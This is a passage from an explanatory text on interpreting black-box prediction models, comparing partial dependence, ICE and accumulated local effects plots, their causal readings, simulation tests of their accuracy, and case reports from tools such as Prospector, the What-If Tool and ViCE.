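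Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, worries that PD uses combinations of features that make sense but don't occur in the training data, because a flexible model may predict almost anything for them. This concerns her more than the impossible inputs that critics often object to, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this problem. She fitted two random forests with different settings to the same 2,000 simulated cases, in which two features had a correlation of −0.9. Each forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the outcome, but on a grid covering every combination of the two features, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133.

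### Why averaging similar cases doesn't solve it

One remedy is to leave the rows unedited and calculate the height of the curve at a BMI of 30 by averaging the predictions for people whose actual BMI is about 30. Apley and Zhu call the result an M plot. It requires no extrapolation, because every input is a real case.

People with different BMIs also differ in other ways. If heavier patients tend to have higher glucose, an M plot of predicted risk against BMI will rise even if the model does not use BMI. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. In the example where x1 always equals x2, the M plot runs through 0, 2 and 4, so it has a slope of 2. Half of that slope comes from x1, and half comes from x2 rising with it.

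An M plot works well for showing what score people with a BMI of 30 typically get, but it is a bad way to find out how the model uses BMI. Grömping points out that Friedman had already criticised it for this in 2001, and says she knows of no scientific recommendation for using it.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu wanted a curve that stays close to the data, as an M plot does, without absorbing the effects of correlated features. Their solution was to average small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. They called the result an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve and built it like this:

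1. Cut the range of x1 into K intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, query the model twice, once with x1 at the lower end of the row's interval and once with x1 at the upper end. Leave the row's other features at their real values.
3. Subtract the first output from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

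Before the final shift, the height of the curve at the upper end of interval k is

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ, where Dⱼ is the average of f(upper end, rᵢ) − f(lower end, rᵢ) over the rows in interval j

The formal definition takes the limit as the intervals shrink. If f is smooth, this means averaging the slope of f with respect to x1 over the cases at each value of x1, then integrating.

Using only the rows in each interval keeps the queries near real cases. A patient with a BMI of 31 might get queries at 30 and 32, but never at 15. The subtraction removes what correlated features such as glucose add to the score, because both queries for a row use the same glucose level. Apley and Zhu liken this to the paired comparisons used to block out nuisance factors in experiments.

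In the example where x1 equals x2, consider a row where both features are 1.05. Moving x1 across the interval from 1.0 to 1.2 changes the plain x1 term by 0.2 and the squared term by 10 × (0.15² − 0.05²), which is also 0.2, for a total of 0.4. For a row at 1.15, the squared term changes by −0.2, so the total is 0. The average change for the two rows is 0.2, the width of the interval. The same happens in every interval, because each row below the middle has a matching row above it. Each interval therefore adds its width to the curve, which makes the curve a straight line with a slope of 1.

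| Value of x1 | Real prediction (also the M plot) | PD | ALE, shifted to start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.3 | 2 |

The ALE curve for x2 also has a slope of 1, so the two slopes add up to the slope of 2 in the real predictions, without counting either feature's effect twice.

ALE also needs fewer model queries than PD. However many intervals there are, an ALE curve takes 2 × n queries and a two-feature surface takes 4 × n. With 50 grid values, PD needs 25 times as many queries for a curve and 625 times as many for a surface. Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop, using a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, from 17,393 hours of records. With 100 intervals, an ALE surface took less than a second and a PD surface took about eight minutes.

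The two methods also gave different answers for the bicycle model. In the ALE curve for how warm it felt outside, rentals rose until about 26 °C and then fell, while in the PD curve they kept rising even beyond 40 °C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. That is fairly weak evidence, since a faithful plot of a model that is wrong about cyclists would also look wrong. A better reason to distrust the PD curve is that it averages in predictions for January hours that felt like 40 °C, and the records contain no information about such hours.

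ALE needs a feature's values to be ordered, so somebody has to impose an order on categories that have no natural one, such as type of medication. The curve's overall height has no meaning, so it can't show whether the typical risk is 2% or 20%. The curve is also easy to misread, because a rise between a BMI of 20 and a BMI of 40 is made up of small steps measured on different people. Apley and Zhu warn against taking it as what would happen if one case moved across the whole range while everything else stayed fixed.

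### Which curve is the better target

For many models, the choice between PD and ALE makes no difference. If the model adds x1's contribution to the rest, both curves recover that contribution. The curves also agree if x1 is independent of the other features, because averaging over all cases then gives the same result as averaging over similar cases. They can differ by more than sampling error only when x1 is correlated with another feature and also interacts with a feature, not necessarily the same one. Drawing both curves is therefore useful, and adding an ALE curve to a PD curve takes little extra effort.

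When the PD and ALE curves do differ, it isn't obvious which one to believe. The earlier model, which returns x1 for half of the rows and −x1 for the other half, has a flat PD curve. Its ALE curve is also flat if x1 has the same distribution in both halves, because the rising and falling predictions cancel in every interval. But if the rows that use −x1 all have negative values of x1, and the rows that use x1 all have positive ones, the PD curve is still flat while the ALE curve falls until zero and then rises. The ALE curve describes how predictions respond to small changes in x1 among the rows that exist, whereas the PD curve describes the average response if any row could have any value of x1.

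Apley and Zhu discuss a smoother version, in which f = x1 × x2 and the two features have standard normal distributions with correlation ρ. The PD curve for x1 is zero everywhere, and the ALE curve is the parabola ½ρ(x1² − 1). They suggest the parabola might be more revealing, but call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should read a one-feature curve in isolation when interactions are this strong.

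Grömping thinks more is at stake, because a one-feature curve is usually the first thing an analyst looks at, before anyone knows about the interactions. Her test case is

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1(x1 × x2)

where x1 has a mean of 10 and x2 has a mean of 50. The PD curve for x2 has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation between the features. The ALE curve depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | PD slope | ALE slope at x2 = 40 | ALE slope at x2 = 60 |
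|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

So the same formula produces a straight line in one population and curves that bend in opposite directions in two others. Grömping considers this the same kind of conceptual flaw that M plots have, because a correlated feature not on the chart changes the curve's shape. She concludes that PD is the only conceptually convincing target.

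The ALE slopes are correct, however. When the correlation is −0.9, cases with x2 = 40 have an average x1 of 13.6, and for them the model's output rises by 0.86 per unit of x2. But Grömping is right that a reader can't tell from the bend whether the model is non-linear in x2 or the mix of cases changes along the axis.

Her own results also limit the argument for PD to models that extrapolate well, like the linear formula above. When she fitted a random forest to data with a correlation of −0.9, the PD curve for x2 was almost flat, whereas the ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range, where most of the data lay. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, instead want methods for interpreting a fitted model to avoid extrapolation, because correlated features are the norm in large observational datasets.

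ALE seems the safer default for a flexible model with strongly correlated features, since a PD curve may then consist mostly of predictions that nobody has reason to trust. PD is the better choice when unusual combinations of feature values are of interest. If a website lets applicants type in any values, the model may well receive x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, and an auditor would want to know that it outputs 42.

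### Splitting the data where the curves diverge

When ICE curves spread widely, both PD and ALE average over cases where the model behaves differently. An inspector can instead split the data into regions and draw one curve for each. In the model with two opposite slopes, separating the two halves of the rows gives one curve with slope 1 and another with slope −1, and each describes its rows exactly.

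Grömping proposes a simple version that she calls a stratified PD plot. The analyst divides the rows into groups by a correlated feature, computes a PD curve within each group, and draws it only over the values of x1 that occur in that group. She tried it on a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars from features including engine displacement and horsepower, which have a correlation of about 0.9. As displacement increased, predicted miles per gallon fell steeply in the group with the lowest horsepower but stayed almost flat in the group with the highest, a difference that a single curve would have hidden by blending the two groups.

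Splitting on a correlated feature also reduces extrapolation. In the example where x1 equals x2, suppose we split the data by x2 into ten groups, each 0.2 wide. Within a group, the PD procedure never separates x1 from x2 by more than 0.2, so the squared term adds at most 0.4 to any output, compared with 40 before. Each short curve sags slightly in the middle but rises by 0.2 from one end to the other, giving an average slope of 1, the same as ALE.

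*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents GADGET, a method that automates the choice of where to split the feature space into regions. It looks for splits that make the local effects within each region as similar as possible, then draws PD or ALE curves for the regions. In a simulation with three features, the local effects of x2 were nearly the same across its range, but those of x3 differed sharply around x3 = 0. After the split, straight regional ALE curves represented the local effects well. If no interactions remain within a region, its curves recover each feature's own contribution there, as they would for an additive model.

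Splitting the data into regions produces more charts, with less data behind each one. Three rounds of splitting can produce eight regions, so a model with 50 features could need up to 400 curves. The method also can't split on something that isn't recorded in the data. Even so, a few regional curves are usually better than an average curve that doesn't describe anyone in the data.

### When a curve supports a causal claim

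Like a single probe, these curves describe the model, but a doctor may want to know whether lowering a patient's BMI would actually lower their risk of diabetes. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that PD can sometimes answer such questions because its formula is identical to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment formula from the study of causation.

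Pearl's formula gives the average outcome if someone intervened to set x1 to v for everyone. It takes the expected outcome for people with x1 = v and other features r, then averages it over the distribution of r in the whole population. A good predictive model f estimates that expected outcome, so substituting f into the formula gives PD(v).

The formula is valid only if none of the other features in the average is an effect of x1 and those features together block every "back-door path" between x1 and the outcome, which roughly means accounting for all common causes of the two. Neither condition can be checked by querying the model. Zhao and Hastie therefore say that reading a PD curve causally requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what, and suitable plots.

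BMI in a diabetes model probably fails the first condition. If extra weight raises blood glucose, a PD curve for BMI leaves out the part of the harm that runs through glucose, because it holds glucose fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD curves show natural direct effects, meaning the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had before. It also defines a total dependence plot, in which the other features respond to the change as well. To draw one, the analyst must supply a causal model of how the features affect one another, and errors in that model can make the plot wrong.

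Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In data on 506 areas of Boston, homes farther from the main employment centres tend to cost more. Zhao and Hastie argue that little else in the data could cause an area's location, so they treat this trend as the total effect of distance. But the ICE curves from a random forest, which hold crime and the other attributes fixed, slope downward. If two areas are otherwise alike, the model predicts a higher price for the one closer to the centres, although the difference is substantial only very near them.

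Zhao and Hastie also examined air pollution, which they assumed was not a cause of any other feature in the model. The PD curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million. In the random forest, every ICE curve dropped sharply near that level. This might be a real threshold in what people will pay for clean air, or pollution might be a proxy for something unmeasured. They do not decide between these explanations, and they emphasise that such plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

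In *Causal Perspectives*, a talk on Apley and Zhu's paper, Zhao (2024) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. Unmeasured common causes don't interfere with explaining the model, because its output depends only on its inputs. A patient's diet can affect whether she develops diabetes, but it can't affect her score unless diet is one of the features.

Zhu and Apley illustrate the gap with the history of scurvy. A model that predicted sailors' scurvy from their citrus consumption would have been accurate, and its curve would have fallen as consumption rose. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because the protection came from vitamin C, which boiling degrades and the model did not include.

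## Simulation tests of how accurate the plots are

Apley and Zhu preferred their ALE curve for bicycle rentals because it agreed with common sense. With real data there is often no better check, because nobody knows the true relation between temperature and rentals. In a simulation, researchers choose the true function themselves. They generate data from it, train a model on the data, plot the model's behaviour and measure how far the plot departs from the curve the true function would give.

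### Truth about the model and truth about the world

A plot can describe a model, f, accurately but misrepresent t, the process that generated the data. Suppose the risk of diabetes jumps when glucose passes 140, but a model has learned a smooth rise. A plot showing a smooth curve is then right about the model but wrong about the disease. A patient who wants to know how a hospital scored her needs a plot that is accurate about f, while a medical researcher looking for thresholds needs one that is accurate about t.

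Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, want to learn about t. They contrast this aim with a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. Zhu and Apley favour the second aim. They accept that any summary of a badly trained model will be misleading, but they blame the model, and think a method can only be expected to interpret the available model accurately. Both aims are reasonable, but when a simulation compares a plot with t, the measured error includes the model's mistakes as well as any made in drawing the plot.

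### Four sources of error

Heiß and colleagues worked out how to separate these mistakes. Imagine training the same kind of model on many fresh datasets and drawing a PD or ALE curve each time. At any point on the curve, the average squared distance from the true curve is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all these models. Random forests, for instance, can produce it by flattening a slope near the edges of the data. Model variance is the scatter among models trained on different cases. The estimation errors arise even for a single fixed model, because the program averages over a limited number of rows. Estimation variance is the scatter from one sample of rows to another, and estimation bias is any consistent gap between the plotted curve and the model's exact curve. All four errors matter to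 someone who wants to learn about t, but only the estimation errors matter to an auditor with a finished model.

Each point on a PD curve is an average of n predictions, so if the predictions are independent, its estimation variance is the variance of one prediction divided by n. For example, if patients' predicted risks at a BMI of 30 have a standard deviation of 0.2, the curve's typical error there is 0.02 with 100 patients and 0.002 with 10,000.

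If the feature has no interactions in the model, centring the curve removes even this error. All the centred ICE curves are then identical, so any sample of rows gives the same average.

ALE is more sensitive to sample size than PD. With K intervals containing equal numbers of rows, only n/K rows contribute to each average change, so the variance of each average is proportional to K/n instead of 1/n. With 1,000 rows and 100 intervals, each step of an ALE curve uses ten rows, while each point on a PD curve uses all 1,000. An error in one step also affects every later point. If f is smooth, narrower intervals contain smaller changes, which roughly cancels the extra variance. A tree-based model's predictions change in jumps that don't shrink with the interval, so ALE curves for such models can be much noisier. Here too the variance comes from interactions, because without them every row in an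 interval gives the same change.

A PD curve has no estimation bias when it is computed from fresh rows, meaning rows the model wasn't trained on, but it may have some when computed from training rows, because the model was fitted to them. An ALE curve can be biased even with fresh rows, because its intervals have some width and some may contain no rows.

### Training data or holdout data

Practitioners disagree about which rows to use for a plot. Some use the training data because there are more of them, and others use holdout data because the model may have overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training cases. Heiß and colleagues tested both choices on three true functions:

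| Name | True function | Features in the function |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNormalCorrelated | x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2 | two, with a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman1 | 10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − ½)² + 10x4 + 5x5 | five, independent |
| Feynman I.29.16 | √(x1² + x2² + 2x1x2 cos(θ1 − θ2)) | four, independent |

The last function comes from the physics of wave interference. The researchers added two irrelevant features to each dataset, along with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. They trained generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth functions of single features and pairs of features, and boosted trees, using the program XGBoost. They tuned one version of each to predict new data well and deliberately overfitted another.

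Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 rows. The researchers drew the curves in three ways. They trained a model on all the rows and plotted it with the same rows, or trained it on 80% of the rows and plotted it with the other 20%, the validation set. They also used cross-validation, training five models on different 80% portions, plotting each with the remaining 20% and averaging the five curves. They repeated every combination 30 times and compared the centred curves with the truth on a grid of 100 feature values.

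Plotting with training data did not visibly reduce accuracy. For tuned boosted trees with 10,000 rows of the correlated data, the PD curve for x1 had a bias of 0.41 with training rows and 0.42 with either cross-validation or validation rows. The number of rows mattered more. With 1,250 rows, the ALE curve for x1 had a mean squared error of 0.016 with training rows, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 with validation rows.

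To separate the two kinds of variance, the researchers held each trained model fixed and redrew its curves with 30 new samples. These are the results for tuned boosted trees and feature x1 of Friedman1, with 1,250 rows:

| Variance | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, from the model | 0.0209 | 0.0241 | 0.0182 |
| PD, from estimation | 0.0008 | 0.0039 | 0.0008 |
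| ALE, from the model | 0.0229 | 0.0200 | 0.0147 |
| ALE, from estimation | 0.0108 | 0.0737 | 0.0152 |

The validation set has a fifth as many rows as the training set, and PD's estimation variance is about five times as large on it, as expected from the 1/n rule. ALE's estimation variance is nearly seven times as large, but the ALE figures are rough. For some other features, the estimation variance exceeded the total variance, which is impossible. Heiß and colleagues attribute this to unstable assignment of rows to intervals.

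Cross-validation reduces model variance by averaging over five models, which helps most when the models overfit. For the overfitted trees on the same data, the total variance of the PD curve was 0.086 with training rows and 0.046 with cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a robust alternative.

That advice suits someone who wants to learn about t. An auditor should instead plot the model the hospital uses, because a cross-validated curve describes an average of five models, and the hospital may use none of them. The auditor also doesn't have to choose between training and holdout rows. PD and ALE curves don't use outcomes, so the auditor can use the records of any relevant patients, including those whose outcomes aren't known yet.

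The researchers also applied both methods to true functions without fitting a model, using ten to a million rows. PD's error for x1 of Friedman1 fell roughly as 1/n. Its error for x4, which has no interactions, was negligible at every sample size. ALE's error for x1 fell more like K/n in small samples and closer to 1/n in large ones. Its error for x4 dropped sharply once there were as many rows as intervals.

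### When more data does not help

The same experiments allow a comparison of PD with ALE. These are the mean squared errors for x1 with tuned boosted trees and validation rows, each measured against the method's own true curve:

| Data | Total rows | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated (SimpleNormalCorrelated) | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Correlated (SimpleNormalCorrelated) | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
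| Independent (Friedman1) | 1,250 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Independent (Friedman1) | 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

PD was more accurate when the features were independent, and ALE was far more accurate when they were correlated. In the correlated data, the true PD curve for x1 is a straight line with a slope of 1. With 1,250 rows, the plotted curve was typically off by about 0.55, more than half the feature's standard deviation. About 96% of the squared error was bias, so even eight times as much data didn't halve the error.

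The tuned GAM missed the same line by only about 0.09, probably because a GAM with smooth terms for pairs of features can extrapolate a term like x1x2 into regions without data, while boosted trees can't. This is another reason to use ALE when a flexible model is fitted to strongly correlated features, provided there are enough rows.

### Shuffling correlated features

Hooker and colleagues studied the same problem in Breiman's shuffling measure of importance, which edits one feature at a time, as PD and ICE do. Their true function was

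y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance. Only x1 and x2 were ever correlated. The researchers trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model in each of 50 simulations with 2,000 cases.

With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The ranking therefore goes wrong only when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, which Hooker and colleagues note is very common in practice.

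They used a smaller example to show why. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Shuffling creates cases with a high x1 and a low x2, which hardly occur in the data. Some trees in a random forest group such a case with training cases where both features are high, and others group it with cases where both are low. Changing x2 therefore changes the forest's prediction, so x2 appears to matter. Neural networks fail differently, in that the predictions of 100 networks trained on similar data disagreed more the farther a case was from the training data.

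For an auditor, part of this result is correct, because the forest does respond to x2 when it receives such cases. The measure describes the forest accurately, even though it misdescribes t.

Hooker and colleagues recommend replacing the feature's values with ones drawn to be plausible given the other features, or training a new model without the feature's information, or ideally both. Retraining requires the training data and outcomes, so an outsider who can only query the model can't do it. These remedies also rate correlated features below what their coefficients suggest, because x1 contains much of the same information as x2. Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a problem as extrapolation, since two features that both affect the predictions may both look unimportant. They propose an importance measure based on ALE. In their tests, it agreed closely with shuffling when the model extrapolated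 well, and came closer than shuffling to reasonable versions of the truth when the model did not.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) tests new remedies on the same ten-feature function. One remedy converts every feature to a normal distribution, predicts each from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that this preserves the original distribution if the features follow a Gaussian copula, a way of linking features through an underlying normal distribution. But Hooker and colleagues generated x1 and x2 with a Gaussian copula, so the test data meet this assumption by design, and success on them would not show that the remedy works on hospital records.

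### A line-up test for interactions

A plot from real data can also mislead by showing an interaction that exists only in the model. ICE curves may diverge because two features interact in the world, or because a flexible model has fitted noise. Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test to tell these apart, using simulated outcomes for real cases:

1. Fit an additive model, g(x1) + h(r), to the real data and record its errors.
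2. Add randomly rearranged errors to the additive model's predictions to create new outcomes. In these outcomes, x1 has no interactions.
3. Train the original kind of model on the new outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, then hide the real plot among them.

A viewer then picks the plot that looks different. If x1 has no real interactions, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level.

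One line-up test used data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but the ICE curves crossed. For individual patients, the model predicted that switching from therapy to the drug would change the depression score by anything from −3 to +3 points. It generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients. The real plot stood out clearly in the line-up.

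The result was weaker for a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The ICE curves for pH diverged, but viewers could easily have confused the real plot with one of the 19 others, so Goldstein and colleagues saw only modest evidence of an interaction. Without the line-up, an analyst might well have taken the diverging curves as clear evidence of one.

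Goldstein and colleagues reached both verdicts themselves, and a proper test needs viewers who haven't already seen the real plot, as well as the training data and 19 more rounds of training. The result also depends on the additive model in step 1, because a poor fit there could make the artificial plots look different from the real one for reasons unrelated to interactions.

### What simulations cannot show

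A simulation's result can depend on the choice of true function. In another simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome was 10x1², plus 1 if x2 was at least zero, plus noise. The data contained no cases where both features were positive. A random forest continued the rising curve into that empty region, as the true function does. Someone who ran only this simulation might conclude that extrapolation by random forests is harmless.

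Whether any of these functions resembles a real problem is a matter of judgement. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of model on a few features, and they did not test plots of cases from a different population than the training cases. Hooker and colleagues kept the noise small to make the effects clearer. Diabetes records have far more features and much noisier outcomes than these simulations, and nobody can check how closely a formula matches the process that produced the records, because that process is unknown.

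Mean squared error also doesn't measure whether readers would draw the right conclusion from the plot. A risk curve could be close to the truth almost everywhere and still have a small false jump at a glucose level of 140, which a doctor might mistake for a threshold. Another curve could have a larger error because it is slightly too steep throughout, yet lead the doctor to the right conclusion. Only experiments with people can show how often readers draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate plot.

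## Case reports from changing inputs and watching predictions

Nobody knows the true function behind a working model's data, but an analyst can sometimes trace an odd shape in a plot to its cause by checking the data or the code. Most of the published evidence for interactive inspection tools consists of such cases, in which the people who built a tool report what its users noticed and what those users found when they investigated.

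### Prospector

An early example is Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) described in *Interacting with Predictions*. It displays a single patient as a scrollable list of horizontal bars, one per feature. Each bar spans the feature's range, and the colour at each point shows the risk the model predicts for that value. A circle marks the patient's actual value. Krause and colleagues call these partial dependence bars. They show a curve's values by colour instead of height, so many fit on one screen.

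The user can drag any circle to a new value and immediately see the new score, as when the score for Perer's patient dropped from 0.95 to 0.45. If the program has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out, and the slider snaps back to the last possible value. This stops a user from entering a BMI of zero, but it may not stop them from entering a combination of individually possible values that no patient could have.

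Prospector can sort the list of features by the model's own feature weights, if the model has any, or by their importance for the individual patient, measured using only partial dependence. It can also sort by "impactful changes", which puts first the features where an edit would most change the patient's predicted risk. A white circle on each bar marks the suggested value.

Such a suggestion lowers the score but may not make the patient healthier. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group* (2019) asked whether the system was meant for doctors, patients, data scientists or experts in the disease. This matters because a patient might follow a strange suggestion that a data scientist might treat as a sign of a bug. The group also worried that patients could manipulate the values, though it thought that some control might help them make informed decisions.

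### The dip in the glucose curve

Five data scientists used Prospector for four months while working on models that predicted the onset of diabetes in 4,000 patients, according to Perer. The most instructive result was a plot of predicted risk against glucose. Risk should rise with glucose, but the curve dipped at a reading of about 105. A histogram below the curve showed that most patients had exactly the average glucose value. Real laboratory results are never that uniform. Someone had filled in the average for the many patients who had no reading.

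To see how this produces a valley, suppose 1,000 patients have a recorded glucose of 105, but only 100 of them were actually measured. Of those 100, 15 develop diabetes. The other 900 were never tested, perhaps because they seemed healthy, and 45 of them develop diabetes. The combined group has 60 cases in 1,000, so the model trained on it predicts a risk of 6% at 105. If the risk is 14% at 100 and 16% at 110, the curve dips to 6% between them.

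A patient who really has a reading of 105 therefore gets a score that is much too low. The model's overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because 6% is about right for the 900 untested patients. The valley could also lead the program to make bad suggestions, such as moving a high-risk patient's glucose to exactly 105.

The histogram alone would have revealed the spike of identical values, but the curve showed that the spike affected predictions. It could show this only because the model was flexible enough to learn a separate risk for a narrow band of readings. In an ordinary logistic regression, the curve for glucose can only rise or only fall, so the same faulty data would have produced a smooth line with no sign of the problem.

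In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) study the problem using "glass-box" models, which are accurate but built to be readable. An analyst can read a feature's curve from such a model without averaging over edited patient records. Black-box inspection is therefore not the only way to find the glucose problem.

### The What-If Tool

Prospector was built around medical records. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general system from Google that needs only a trained model and a sample of data. Users can edit a case and rerun the model without writing code, and the system can load about 100,000 rows of a typical table on a laptop.

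It can also search for a counterfactual, an input similar to a given one for which the model's decision differs. If a model refuses someone a loan, the tool finds the most similar person in the loaded data whose loan the model would approve. To measure similarity, it adds up a difference d for each feature:

- For a number, d is the gap between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation.
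- For a category, d is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the dataset would share a value.

This sum is called the L1 distance. Users can choose the L2 distance instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

If two people differ in age by seven years and the standard deviation of age is 14, age adds 0.5 to the distance between them. In a sample of 339 men and 161 women, two random people have the same sex about 56% of the time, so a difference in sex adds 0.56. If a categorical feature has 1,000 equally common values, a mismatch adds only 0.001. The distance between two people is therefore almost zero when they differ only in a categorical feature with many possible values, however much that feature affects the prediction.

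The tool can draw a curve for one case or for all the loaded cases. Wexler and colleagues call both "partial dependence plots", but the curve for one case is an ICE curve, and their "global" version is the usual PD curve.

When a user loads two models, the tool plots one model's scores against the other's. Cases where the models agree lie near the diagonal, and the user can click on a case far from it to investigate the disagreement.

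### A counterfactual that seemed to contradict an edit

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this with US census records. A neural network and a linear model each predict whether the people in 500 test cases earn at least $50,000 a year. For one person, with a capital gain of $3,411, the linear model predicts a high income, but the neural network gives that outcome a score of only 0.336.

Raising the person's capital gain to $20,000 lifts the network's score to 0.991. But the nearest counterfactual, a similar person whom the network does classify as a high earner, has a capital gain of zero, so a larger capital gain may not always raise the score.

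| Input to the neural network | Capital gain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original person | $3,411 | low income (0.336) |
| Same person, edited | $20,000 | high income (0.991) |
| Nearest counterfactual, a different person | $0 | high income |

The ICE curve for capital gain explains most of the puzzle. The network's score dips for small gains and is higher at zero and for large gains. About 90% of people in the data have a capital gain of zero, so a zero is weak evidence about someone's income, and the network has learned to mostly ignore it. The original person's gain falls in the dip, so changing it in either direction raises the score. The linear model's curve only rises, because a linear model can't learn a dip.

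Some doubt remains about the left end of the curve. Wexler and colleagues write in their main text that a zero indicates high income, but in a caption they write that it doesn't necessarily indicate high or low income. The counterfactual person is also slightly younger and works longer hours, and the longer hours might account for part of the change. The leftmost point of the ICE curve can test this, because it shows the prediction when the original person's capital gain is set to zero and nothing else changes.

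A user could easily miss the dip because, by default, the tool evaluates the model at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If gains run from $0 to $100,000, the first two values are $0 and about $11,100, and the plot joins them with a straight line that doesn't show the dip at $3,411. The user has to choose a narrower range to see it.

The distance formula also helps explain why the tool picked someone with no capital gain. A few very large gains inflate the feature's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were $7,000, the gap between $3,411 and zero would add 0.49 to the distance, less than a difference in sex would.

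### Three uses outside the demonstration

Wexler and colleagues also report three cases in which other people used the tool on their own problems.

A machine learning researcher at a large technology company used 2,000 random test cases to examine a model already in production. The researcher edited individual cases and then looked at their curves. One feature that should have had a large effect had a completely flat curve for every case the researcher opened. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the deployed model. The bug had existed for some time without anyone noticing.

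Opposite effects can cancel out in a PD curve but not in the curve for a single case, so the curves for individual cases were important here. Querying the model in service also had an advantage over reading its weights. The fault lay in the code that supplied the inputs, so the weights may well have looked normal if the feature was present during training.

In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from a patient's earlier measurement, the time since then and some other features. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and found that, for the older version, the value to be predicted was almost always larger than the measurement given as input. The code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model had learned to predict the earlier measurement from the later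 one.

The usual accuracy tests had missed the fault because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data, so the model did well on all three. The engineer said, "The model was just solving a different problem." Comparing the two models' outputs prompted the investigation, but an ordinary plot of the data located the fault. Someone who had plotted the data first might have found it without querying either model.

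The users in the third case were MIT students studying stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They started from more than 150,000 police records from 2011 to 2015 and trained a linear model to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, as well as the place, the time and the officer's name. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. The students had not planned to study individual officers, but they concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than anything else.

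The distance formula weakens this conclusion. If the tool treated the officer as a category with hundreds of values, changing the officer added almost nothing to the distance, while changing race added much more. The tool would therefore tend to offer counterfactuals that differed in the officer. The pairs show that the officer could affect the model's decision, but not that the officer had the largest effect. A fair comparison would change the officer and the race separately in the same encounters and measure how far each change moved the score. Since the model was linear, the students could also have compared its weights.

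The model imitated the police department's past decisions using only the recorded features, and officers who work in different neighbourhoods or on different shifts may face situations that the records don't describe. The result still gave the students a good reason to look more closely at individual officers, which they might not otherwise have done.

### Searching for a counterfactual that isn't in the data

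The nearest real case may differ from the original in many ways, especially in a small dataset. An alternative is to construct a counterfactual by editing the original case. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) presents ViCE, a tool that does this for tables of numbers.

ViCE divides each feature's range into ten bins, the middle eight of which are each half a standard deviation wide. The program tries moving each feature in turn up or down by one bin, queries the model each time, and keeps the single move that brings the score closest to the other class. It repeats this until the prediction flips or it reaches a limit. The default limits are five changed features and five bins of movement per feature. With eight features, each round takes at most 16 queries. Users can lock features that a person can't change, such as age.

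The search doesn't examine every combination of changes, so it can miss a counterfactual that exists. Suppose a lender's model approves an application only if income and savings both rise by one bin. If raising either alone leaves the score unchanged, the search has nothing to guide it towards raising both. Even when an applicant sees no suggestion, some change might still reverse the decision.

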